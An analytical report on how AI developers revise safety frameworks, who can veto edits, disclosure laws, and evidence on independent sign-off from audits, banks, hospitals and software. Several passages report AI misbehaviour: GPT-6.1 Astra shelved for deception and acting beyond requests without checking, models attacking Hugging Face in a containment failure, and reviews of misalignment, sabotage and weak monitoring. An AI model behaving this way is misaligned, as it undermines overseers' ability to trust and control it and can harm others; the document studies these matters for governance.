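The third premise is that it is better to withdraw a promise than to leave it in place when nobody will honour it. Karnofsky argues that if Anthropic had waited until the promise became inconvenient, other developers would have learned that they could discard theirs in the same way. He adds that the policy always allowed for revision, including when rivals had no similar limits.

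Mowshowitz, one of Anthropic's critics, partly agrees. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that officially breaking the commitments shows more integrity than silently breaking them later or, especially, changing the policy just before a release.

Others had taken the promise seriously. A commenter reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise, but he had seen few specific examples of who promised what. The thread's main example was a comment by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who replied that he had only meant that the policy made its conditions for pausing clear.

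The same commenter had warned for years that Anthropic couldn't protect its models from state hackers, and says employees dismissed the warning. If that is accurate, the company gained trust by making a promise that at least some outsiders could see it wouldn't keep. Withdrawing the promise corrects the record but doesn't undo the advantages Anthropic got in the meantime.

Anthropic was also more candid about the largest change than about the smaller ones. It explained at length why it had dropped the pause, but Zhu found no mention in that explanation of moving its plans for independent security audits to a separate compliance document. Anthropic did not announce the loosening of October 2024 either, so readers who relied on its announcements would have thought until February 2026 that the original promise was intact.

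### Was it erosion?

The written protection is clearly weaker. Anthropic used to promise to stop when its safeguards were inadequate, and now promises this only if it is well ahead of its competitors. Anthropic defends the change by saying that the whole industry needs stronger measures, and Karnofsky writes that companies can't keep the risk low by themselves. Neither defends it by claiming that the remaining protection is enough. The change is erosion in the sense that protection was reduced and nobody has shown that what remains is adequate.

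Anthropic would call the change to its framework recalibration, since it argues that the old rule was poorly targeted. Some evidence supports this, including the RAND report and Karnofsky's account of the pressure on risk assessments, but that evidence is stronger against the particular security standard than against any promise to pause. Anthropic could have kept a promise to stop for a limited time, or one that applied when outside reviewers found a serious danger.

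The reason for the change, that rivals won't stop, would also justify loosening the framework further. It is an argument against almost any costly safeguard, and it becomes more persuasive as competition increases. Anthropic says it will try not to lower the goals in its roadmap just because it can't meet them. This sets a limit of sorts, but the company itself judges whether it has kept to it.

If Karnofsky is right that no company would have kept such a promise, the change made little difference to Anthropic's conduct, and the main loss is a standard outsiders could use to hold the company to account. Nobody can test his claim, because Anthropic changed the rule before it had to decide whether to follow it.

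### The statement of November 2026

The criticism increased sharply when Anthropic went public. On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

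In its announcement, the Center accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, as reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026). The signatories include both safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should have done instead.

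Anthropic publicly announced and defended its decision to drop the pause, so "quietly" is an unfair description. The word better fits the change of October 2024 and many of the smaller edits in version 3.0. The three-sentence statement doesn't answer the argument that one company pausing alone achieves little. Its point about reputation is harder to dismiss, because a company that attracts money and staff by being more careful than its rivals can't easily excuse a weaker rule by pointing to what those rivals do.

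In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, says that Anthropic has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from today's models, such as ordinary chatbot errors. If she is right, even the original promise left out much of the harm that matters.

### Whether competition is the same cause as a growth metric

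A rule about flattery can loosen as a company keeps whichever small changes raise retention, but that process doesn't explain the revisions to safety frameworks. Hardly anyone uses a chatbot more because its developer has dropped a promise to pause. Developers also can't A/B test a framework, and they revise it a few times a year at most, after long discussion. Karnofsky, for example, spent about a year pushing for version 3.0.

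Competition affects AI developers mainly through release dates and revenue, which are also commercial metrics. A company that pauses may lose customers to a rival within weeks, and the loss will appear in its accounts. Competition and commercial metrics therefore partly overlap as causes, and Karnofsky's remark about damage to the company would apply to either.

Competitive pressure and commercial pressure can exist separately. A charity with no interest in profit would still have a reason not to fall behind if it believed it was the most careful developer. A company with no rivals would still be tempted to make its chatbot more flattering if that kept people talking. OpenAI's clause depends on what another developer releases, and Anthropic's remaining promise depends on how far ahead it is. Neither depends on how many people use the company's products.

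Investors don't always want speed. Anthropic's shares jumped on the news that it was delaying the release of its next model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This is weak evidence, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and other news in the essay that disclosed the delay may have moved the price.

The difference matters for the remedy because a company can drop a retention target on its own, while safety rules that would put it behind its rivals may need a law or an agreement that binds every developer. This also suggests a test of Anthropic's defence. If competition is the real obstacle, the company should welcome a legal duty to pause that applies equally to all developers. The Center's charge about lobbying is relevant here, because if Anthropic fought rules that would have bound its rivals as tightly as itself, the fear of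 falling behind them would not explain its opposition.

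## Who must approve a change

Outsiders can read the edit that removed Anthropic's promise to pause, as well as many other policy edits, but they usually know much less about who could have blocked those changes. METR found some kind of accountability mechanism in all twelve safety frameworks it compared. However, a company can have a safety committee, a responsible officer and a board without giving any of them the power to refuse an edit.

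### Five powers over an edit

Suppose a product manager at the companion chatbot company wants to move the break reminder from one hour to two. Every employee may be allowed to propose this. A staff clinician may be allowed to advise, but the decision-maker can ignore the advice. If the edit can't go ahead until the head of safety agrees, the head of safety has a veto, whatever the company calls it. A board that can restore the old rule afterwards has the power to override. Users who read about the edit in a changelog are only notified.

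Companies often use vague words such as "oversight" for the powers to advise on a policy change, be notified of it, veto it or override it. Advice and notice can influence a decision, because an executive may not want a written objection on file or a hostile headline. But only a veto or an override can stop an edit that the executive is determined to make. An edit subject to veto doesn't take effect until the veto holder approves it, while an edit subject only to override takes effect and stands until someone reverses it.

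OpenAI has published the most about its procedures. It has released an account of the Model Spec, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), a separate document it wrote to meet legal requirements. The table describes 2025 versions of the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which all three companies have since revised.

| Policy | Propose | Advise | Veto | Override | Be notified |
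|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Model Spec | Any employee | Staff in many departments | A "broad set" of unnamed staff | Not public | The public, when a new version appears |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Not public | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board | Board's safety committee |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership and five other officers | Legal department, which runs the process | Not public | Not public | Board's safety committee, board of OpenAI Ireland, and the public within 30 days |
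| Anthropic, constitution | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | The public, when a new version appears |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board | Not public | The public, before the change takes effect |
| Google, guidelines for the Gemini app | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | The public, when a new version appears |
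| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | The public, when a new version appears |
| Meta, Content Risk Standards | Not public | Not public | Legal, public policy and engineering staff | Not public | Nobody outside the company |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | The public, when a new version appears |

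### How OpenAI decides

Dozens of people have written parts of the Model Spec, and many more comment on it. They come from departments including research, product, safety, legal and communications. According to OpenAI, "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final updates. The company hasn't said who these people are, whether one objection can stop an edit, or who decides if the product and safety teams disagree. It reports that real consensus is "often possible" once people write down the trade-offs precisely, though presumably not on the most contentious edits.

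Approvers may also see a change only after someone else has made the real decision. OpenAI describes much of the writing of the Model Spec as "translation", in which staff summarise existing work on behaviour and safety, and it updates the document when a higher-level policy changes. For example, if OpenAI's dates are right, a veto over the May 2024 wording on suicidal users would have come more than a year after the practice changed.

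It is much clearer who decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) presented the group as a way to provide "structured oversight and decision making". But the company's leaders can also decide without it, and OpenAI says explicitly that the group can't "filibuster".

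OpenAI asks the group to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. It is sensible to choose the less disruptive of two safeguards if they work equally well. But the instruction also means that the cost to the business can affect the advice before it reaches the chief executive, who will weigh that cost again.

OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive details. A chief executive who overruled the group could therefore expect colleagues to find out.

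OpenAI's board can reverse a decision or order a different one, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. In October 2025, when Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, the terms confirmed that the committee can halt a release even if the company's thresholds would allow it. This is the strongest check on OpenAI's management. But edits to the rules don't need the board's approval, so a change stands unless the directors notice it and decide to act.

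OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a section called "Update and approval process", but it doesn't name anyone who must approve an update. The framework lists who may propose updates and puts OpenAI's legal department in charge of the process. OpenAI presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which could mean anything from a vote to a briefing.

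The Head of Preparedness is one of the officers who may propose updates. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) had argued that no single team now saw all the risks together, although Jain presumably does if all these leaders report to her. OpenAI's statement didn't mention the post of Head of Preparedness.

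### Anthropic's board and its Trust

On paper, Anthropic gave its board a stronger position. Under the 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board must approve them, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so a change can't take effect just because the directors overlooked it.

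It is less clear whether the officer can stop a change. If the officer and the chief executive must propose it together, either can block it by refusing. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, took the post in October 2024. He knew the models very well but also had a large financial stake in the company.

Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 as a body of people with no financial interest in the company. The trustees elect some of the directors, and Anthropic designed the arrangement to let them eventually choose a majority. They also receive notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company.

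But the Trust can't veto an edit to a safety policy or stop a release. Trustees who disliked an edit could object when Anthropic consulted them and later choose new directors, but choosing new directors is a slow and drastic response to a change in one clause. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

If Anthropic followed its own procedure, the board approved dropping the promise to pause in February 2026 after consulting the Trust. The veto therefore did not prevent the biggest loosening in the policy's history. The directors may simply have found the argument for the change convincing. The procedure doesn't require Anthropic to publish the trustees' advice.

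In February 2025 Google DeepMind assigned internal councils to approve its response when a model nears a danger threshold, and Meta left release decisions to senior leaders. Neither named anyone who must approve changes to the framework itself. A council has much less power to hold back a dangerous model if someone else can change what counts as dangerous.

### Five tests of independence

A veto is worth little if its holder depends on the person who wants the change. Five questions help to show how independent a reviewer is:

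1. Who appoints the reviewer?
2. Who pays the reviewer, and does the reviewer gain if the company grows?
3. What can the reviewer see?
4. Does a refusal stop the change?
5. Do outsiders learn what the reviewer found?

The table applies them to the main bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic, and to the quality control unit that every drug manufacturer in the United States must have.

| Body | Appointed by | Money | Can see | Refusal binds? | Findings public? |
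|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Works for OpenAI | Test reports and other relevant material | No | Partly, when OpenAI explains a major release |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Board of the nonprofit parent | The nonprofit owns a large stake in the company | Reports it asks for | Yes for releases, not clearly for edits | No duty to publish |
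| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | Works for Anthropic | Almost everything | Unclear | Partly, in published reports |
| Anthropic's board | Shareholders and the Trust | Some directors own large stakes | What managers report or directors ask for | Yes | Only the new text |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | No financial stake | What Anthropic shares with it | No | No duty to publish |
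| Drug quality unit | The manufacturer | Works for the manufacturer | All production records | Yes, by law | No, but inspectors can read its records |

No approving body passes all five tests. The approvers of the Model Spec, Google DeepMind's councils and Meta's reviewers are employees too, so they fail at least the tests on appointment and pay. Requiring approval from several departments doesn't solve this problem. Several departments at Meta approved passages that allowed romantic roleplay with children.

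The trustees don't profit from Anthropic's growth, but they can't refuse an edit. The drug quality unit can stop the manufacturer's production line, even though its staff depend on the manufacturer for their jobs.

Under Title 21, part 211 of the US federal regulations, a drug manufacturer's quality unit approves or rejects ingredients, packaging, finished batches and the written procedures that affect a drug's quality. Suppose a factory manager wants to dry tablets for 20 minutes instead of the required 30 to increase output. The manager can draft the change, but the quality unit must review and approve it before it takes effect. If the factory goes ahead without approval, the law treats the tablets as "adulterated" even if they have no defects. The chief executive can replace the unit's head but can't lawfully sell a batch the unit has rejected.

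AI developers could copy part of this without hiring anyone from outside. They could require their safety team to approve any edit that weakens a rule, and promise that the chief executive won't overrule the team. But the company could rewrite that promise like any other written policy, whereas a drug company can't rewrite federal regulations. Checking a tablet's dose is also easier than checking whether a chatbot is making people lonelier, so the safety team would more often have to defend judgements that colleagues could call subjective. The rule doesn't guarantee honesty even at drug companies, since Ranbaxy also had to have a quality unit.

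OpenAI has given its staff a binding power to pause a model's training or testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system, introduced in August 2026, that alerts OpenAI's safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary during either. The teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as NASA's rules did before managers got used to burnt O-rings. No comparable rule is known for edits to the Model Spec.

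In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for secure on-site work, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The pilot could help reviewers see more and the public learn more, but finding a problem doesn't give an assessor a veto.

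A veto can also cause problems. The company that refused all questions about painkillers had a bad rule, and a cautious reviewer with no stake in the product might have kept it for years. OpenAI should not have had to wait for a committee before correcting ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. A company could avoid most of these problems by requiring outside approval only for edits that weaken protection against serious harm. People would disagree about which edits those are, but they should have that argument before an edit takes effect.

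### What the law requires

Two sets of legal duties now apply when a developer changes its safety framework. Neither gives anyone a veto.

California's Senate Bill 53 covers companies that have trained a very large model and earn more than $500 million a year. When these companies materially modify their frameworks, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

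The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories must assess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months. They must attach a changelog to each update that states how and why the framework changed. They must also give the update within five business days to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises large AI models. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

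Thirty days is long enough for an AI developer to loosen a threshold, release a model under it the next day, and explain the change weeks later. California's law also sets no standard for the justification, so a company could say that its competitors have no such rule, even though that wouldn't show that the remaining protection is enough.

The duties may also not cover the documents people care about most. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law. The better-known Preparedness Framework is a separate document, which OpenAI calls the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Apparently, OpenAI could drop one of those extra promises without having to justify it to California, unless the change also affected the legal document. Anthropic has the same arrangement, with a Frontier Compliance Framework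 for the law and a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

On Zhu's strict measure, developers failed to properly announce 60% of material changes in the three revisions before California's law took effect in January 2026, and 67% in the five after it. Zhu notes that so few revisions can't show cause and effect, but observes that the share didn't fall. The largest of the five later revisions, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, accounted for 86 of the 239 material changes. If the duty applies only to Anthropic's compliance document, the comparison is even weaker evidence of whether the law works.

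California's duty doesn't cover model specifications because it concerns catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A rule about flattery, self-harm or romantic roleplay falls outside it even if the total harm across millions of conversations is large. Another California law requires operators of companion chatbots to publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal users, but it doesn't make them justify each revision of their other rules.

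The EU code comes closer, because signatories reporting on a model to the AI Office must include or link to the specification of how they intend it to behave. But they only have to update the report when something undermines the case that the model's most serious risks are acceptable. OpenAI also checks every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. Weakening a rule against flattery would probably not require one.

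A company can also move a subject from one document to another. In April 2025, before either duty existed, OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework and said it would handle it through the Model Spec, its usage policies and investigations of misuse. It disclosed the move in its changelog. OpenAI has since included manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, but it calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers to monitor for manipulation after release.

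### A list of every change

Zhu proposes a stricter duty called enumeration. For each commitment that changes materially, the developer would have to state what changed and whether the commitment became stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. An entry for the companion chatbot might read "Break reminder: after two hours, previously one. Weakened." Readers can't judge a company's justification for changing its rules unless they know what changed.

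The case for such a list is fairly strong, since developers' own accounts leave out so much. Longer accounts don't seem to help. Zhu compared eight revisions using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The share of poorly announced changes had a correlation of only −0.24 with the account's length in words, but −0.58 with its number of separate items. Developers that itemised more tended to leave a smaller share of changes poorly announced, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. Still, a list should take little work to produce, because the developer has both versions and knows which changes it meant to make.

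Zhu adds that a redline would satisfy the duty automatically, but that can't be quite right if the list has to give the direction of each change. In the one redline Zhu checked in full, the marks didn't make clear the direction of two of the five material changes. A company could also mark hundreds of trivial edits and leave readers to find the one that matters. Requiring both the list and the redline would be better, because readers could check each against the other.

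Somebody must also decide which changes are material. California's law doesn't define the term and applies it to the framework as a whole, so a company can treat a change to a single promise as too small to count. Zhu's definition is more precise, but a developer under commercial pressure might apply it less carefully than Zhu did.

The duty would need to cover not only new versions but also files that a developer replaces without changing the version number or address. Zhu found nine such replacements, two of which contained material changes. Developers should also have to keep old versions online. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog that describes four versions, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so nobody outside the company can check the changelog.

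A more serious objection is that companies might respond by promising less. If every weakened promise goes on a public list, a cautious lawyer will write "may" where an engineer would have written "will", and the company will never have to report a weakening. California's law limits this a little by specifying subjects a framework must cover, but a framework can still cover them vaguely.

The proposal is still worth adopting. It would let regulators and journalists add up a policy's small changes over several years and ask whether anyone would have accepted them all at once. It would not stop any of those changes, because it improves notice without changing who decides. It also would not help with private rules such as Meta's unless the company published them first.

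### GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal checks do sometimes stop a release. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it wouldn't release the model. Jain said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them.

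The decision had a commercial cost. OpenAI had described Astra as "state-of-the-art" in areas such as software engineering and science, and it was about to hold its annual developer event. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But it also notes that investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models, so releasing a deceptive one might have cost OpenAI more. The case shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch date for safety, but it may not show that the company will do so when safety is bad for business overall.

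OpenAI had tightened its standards a few weeks earlier. After the July containment failure, in which its models attacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. It announced that this went beyond the current Preparedness Framework and that it would revise the framework later. Tightening the practice before the text was harmless in this case, but it means the company could set new requirements without any published procedure for approving them.

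The same announcement shows how much a rule's effect depends on who interprets it. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and let some other work on Astra continue under tighter security. That might comply with the rule, either because the evidence was too preliminary to trigger it or because the new security measures amount to the missing standard. OpenAI didn't say which, and nobody outside the company had to agree with its interpretation.

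It also isn't publicly known who decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain explained the decision, but she may have made it herself, advised Altman to make it, or announced what the board's committee wanted. The Preparedness Framework would give the final word to the chief executive or a delegate. But deception isn't one of the three kinds of risk that trigger its main rules, so OpenAI may have used a different procedure. If Jain refused and Altman couldn't overrule her, OpenAI's safety chief has a real veto, but if they agreed, the case doesn't show what happens when they disagree.

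OpenAI has not disclosed how high the bar was, whether the company set it before seeing the results, or whether anyone argued for a release. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and thinks governments should make such decisions, because a private company always has a financial reason to release its best model and its rivals may be less careful. A government reviewer would also need the information that OpenAI has not disclosed. OpenAI said it would build later GPT-6 models on the same base as the one it shelved. Unless it publishes comparable results for the shelved model and a later one, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the later model cleared the same bar or a lower one.

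## Does independent sign-off slow harmful drift?

Nobody appears to have changed who must approve edits to an AI developer's policies and then measured how the policies changed. The evidence on independent sign-off is therefore indirect and comes mostly from factories, banks, hospitals and software teams. Some reviewers in these fields made a large difference, while others delayed the work without preventing any problems that anyone could measure.

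### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the strongest evidence, from a two-year randomised trial run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors who lied could lose the right to work, but the regulator hardly checked. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile mill, the most common kind of plant in the study, would cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors evidently reported readings they had never taken.

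The trial covered 473 plants. For a random half of them, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

At the plants that kept the old system, auditors reported that 93% of readings for airborne particles were within the legal limit, most of them just below it. When engineers repeated the measurements, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

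The new system, in which factories didn't choose and pay their auditors, reduced these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, though this result is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because the regulator ordered or threatened a shutdown in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a plant was only slightly over. Honest reports seem to have changed a plant's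 behaviour mainly when someone was likely to act on them.

The trial introduced all the changes together, so it can't show what independence achieved by itself. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, and auditors at ordinary plants became more accurate after engineers had recently re-checked their work. These comparisons offer clues, but the researchers didn't randomise either one. They also doubt that the parts would work separately. An auditor on a fixed fee with no re-checks could keep the money and invent the numbers, and a randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory bill would have little choice but to invent them too.

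In the Gujarat trial, nobody proposed raising the legal pollution limit, and the auditors could not close a plant. The nearest equivalent to these auditors at an AI developer is a reviewer who checks the factual claim behind a policy edit, such as the claim that automated tests catch what human testers catch. The trial gives good reason to distrust such a reviewer if the company picks and pays them. It is weaker evidence about whether a reviewer would refuse an edit whose harm nobody can measure. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who rechecked the auditors' work might eventually collude with them.

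### Risk officers at banks

In the observational study *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) asked whether American banks with powerful risk managers took less risk around the 2008 financial crisis. They scored the 74 largest listed bank holding companies on how strong and independent their risk management was. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was among its five best-paid executives, or if the board's risk committee met often.

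Banks that scored well on risk controls in 2006 had fewer bad loans and less risk of large losses in 2007 and 2008. From 2000 to 2008, higher scores went with lower risk even after adjustments for size, profitability, the chief executive's incentives and permanent differences between banks. The version of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* published in *The Journal of Finance* covers 1995 to 2010. In those years, banks with higher scores also earned a higher return on their assets, so strong controls don't seem to have made them unprofitable.

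A cautious bank might both promote its risk officer and make safer loans, without the promotion causing the safer loans. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences in culture, but a new chief executive could change both in the same year. The score also measures rank more than independence, since the bank still hires and pays the officer. If the relationship is causal, an AI developer might get some benefit just from making its head of safety as senior as its head of product.

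Setting up a committee is apparently not enough to reduce risk. *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021) found that creating a board risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. Many large, complex banks already had one before the Dodd-Frank Act required every bank holding company with more than $10 billion in assets to have one. Stulz and his colleagues argue that a committee can be valuable without making the bank safer, presumably because a bank has to take some risks and a committee can help it choose them. This needn't contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, who measured how much power risk managers had and not just whether a committee existed. That distinction matters for AI because nearly every large developer could already show a regulator some kind of safety committee.

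### When a check becomes routine

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's name and the site of the operation aloud before the first incision. The surgical team checks itself, so this isn't independent approval. But hospitals have tested the checklist on a very large scale, and the results show how a check can work well in a pilot but have disappointing results once it becomes compulsory.

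Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared patients treated before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of serious complications fell from 11% to 7%. *Surgical checklists*, an article on how staff use them, cites these results as reductions of 47% and 36% and calls the evaluations of the checklist "overwhelmingly positive".

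Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the provincial government had required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. The study is the largest of the 13 in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, with more than 100,000 patients before the change and as many after it. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither difference was statistically significant. With that many patients, the study could reliably have detected a fall in deaths of about 15%, but it could have missed a smaller benefit.

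Ontario's patients were already less likely to die, which left less room for improvement. Researchers also helped the eight hospitals in the first study introduce the checklist, and because there was no comparison group, those hospitals might have been improving anyway. Another possible explanation is that many teams in Ontario ticked the boxes without thinking. Hospitals there reported very high compliance, but you can't tell from a completed form whether anyone paid attention.

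Other results are just as uneven. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies, including an American one with 6,935 patients. In that study, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%. Infections after heart surgery rose from 7.4% to 13.9%, though this could easily be chance, and overall deaths hardly changed. The study examined seven kinds of surgery, so it had a fair chance of finding one impressive result by luck.

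Double-checks of medication are closer to independent sign-off. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a risky drug, ideally by working out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at an Australian children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses, and the nurses did one for 94% of them, but only 36 of the checks were independent. In the rest, the first nurse had given the second some information that could influence the result, such as the dose.

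Compulsory double-checks made no significant difference to errors (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). When double-checks were optional, errors were less likely if nurses did one (odds ratio 0.71, confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). Nurses may concentrate more on checks they choose to make, or those who choose to check may be more careful.

The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to establish whether they work. It does show that staff can follow a rule requiring independent checks almost perfectly while hardly ever checking independently. The same could easily happen with policy edits. If a reviewer looks at the test results only after reading the product team's summary, which says the new break reminder is safe, they are in the same position as the second nurse.

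### Outside approval of software changes

Software companies have a procedure that closely resembles sign-off on a policy edit. A programmer writes a change, and a manager or a committee outside the team must approve it before it goes live. DORA, a research group now part of Google, surveys thousands of people who work in software about how their teams approve changes.

In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported several years of these surveys. Teams that needed outside approval released changes less often and took longer to release each one and to recover when something broke. Their changes failed as often as other teams' did. DORA's 2019 report again found no evidence that more formal outside approval was linked to fewer failures. The researchers recommend that programmers on the same team review one another's work and use automated tests to catch most faults.

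The survey findings are correlations. A company may introduce an approval committee because its systems keep breaking, which would make the committee look useless even if it helped. Also, in the surveys, a "failed change" means one that caused an outage or needed an urgent repair. People notice such failures quickly, and often the team that caused them notices first, so an outsider has little to add. The surveys are a serious warning against a committee that knows less than the people it supervises, but they are poor evidence that teams can police slow, hidden harms by themselves.

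### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

AI developers have begun to let outsiders examine their safety claims. These reviews show what a reviewer can learn from private evidence, but none of the reviewers decided whether a policy edit could go ahead.

Anthropic publishes reports on how dangerous it believes its models are. In its 186-page report for August 2026, it raised its risk rating for misalignment (roughly, models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post for security specialists. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

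The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the 186-page public one, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

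Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. To its credit, it did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of their conclusions. Still, reviewers who know that a company can block publication may soften a draft without being asked, and outsiders can't tell whether that has happened.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal documents and interviews with Anthropic employees. For its review of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had access to five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review and written answers to more than two dozen questions.

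Anthropic also argued in February 2026 that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. Anthropic was revising the report around that time, so METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for the changes METR expected. METR's criticism may have prompted some of those changes. If so, a reviewer without a veto can still change a text, as long as the company wants a good review.

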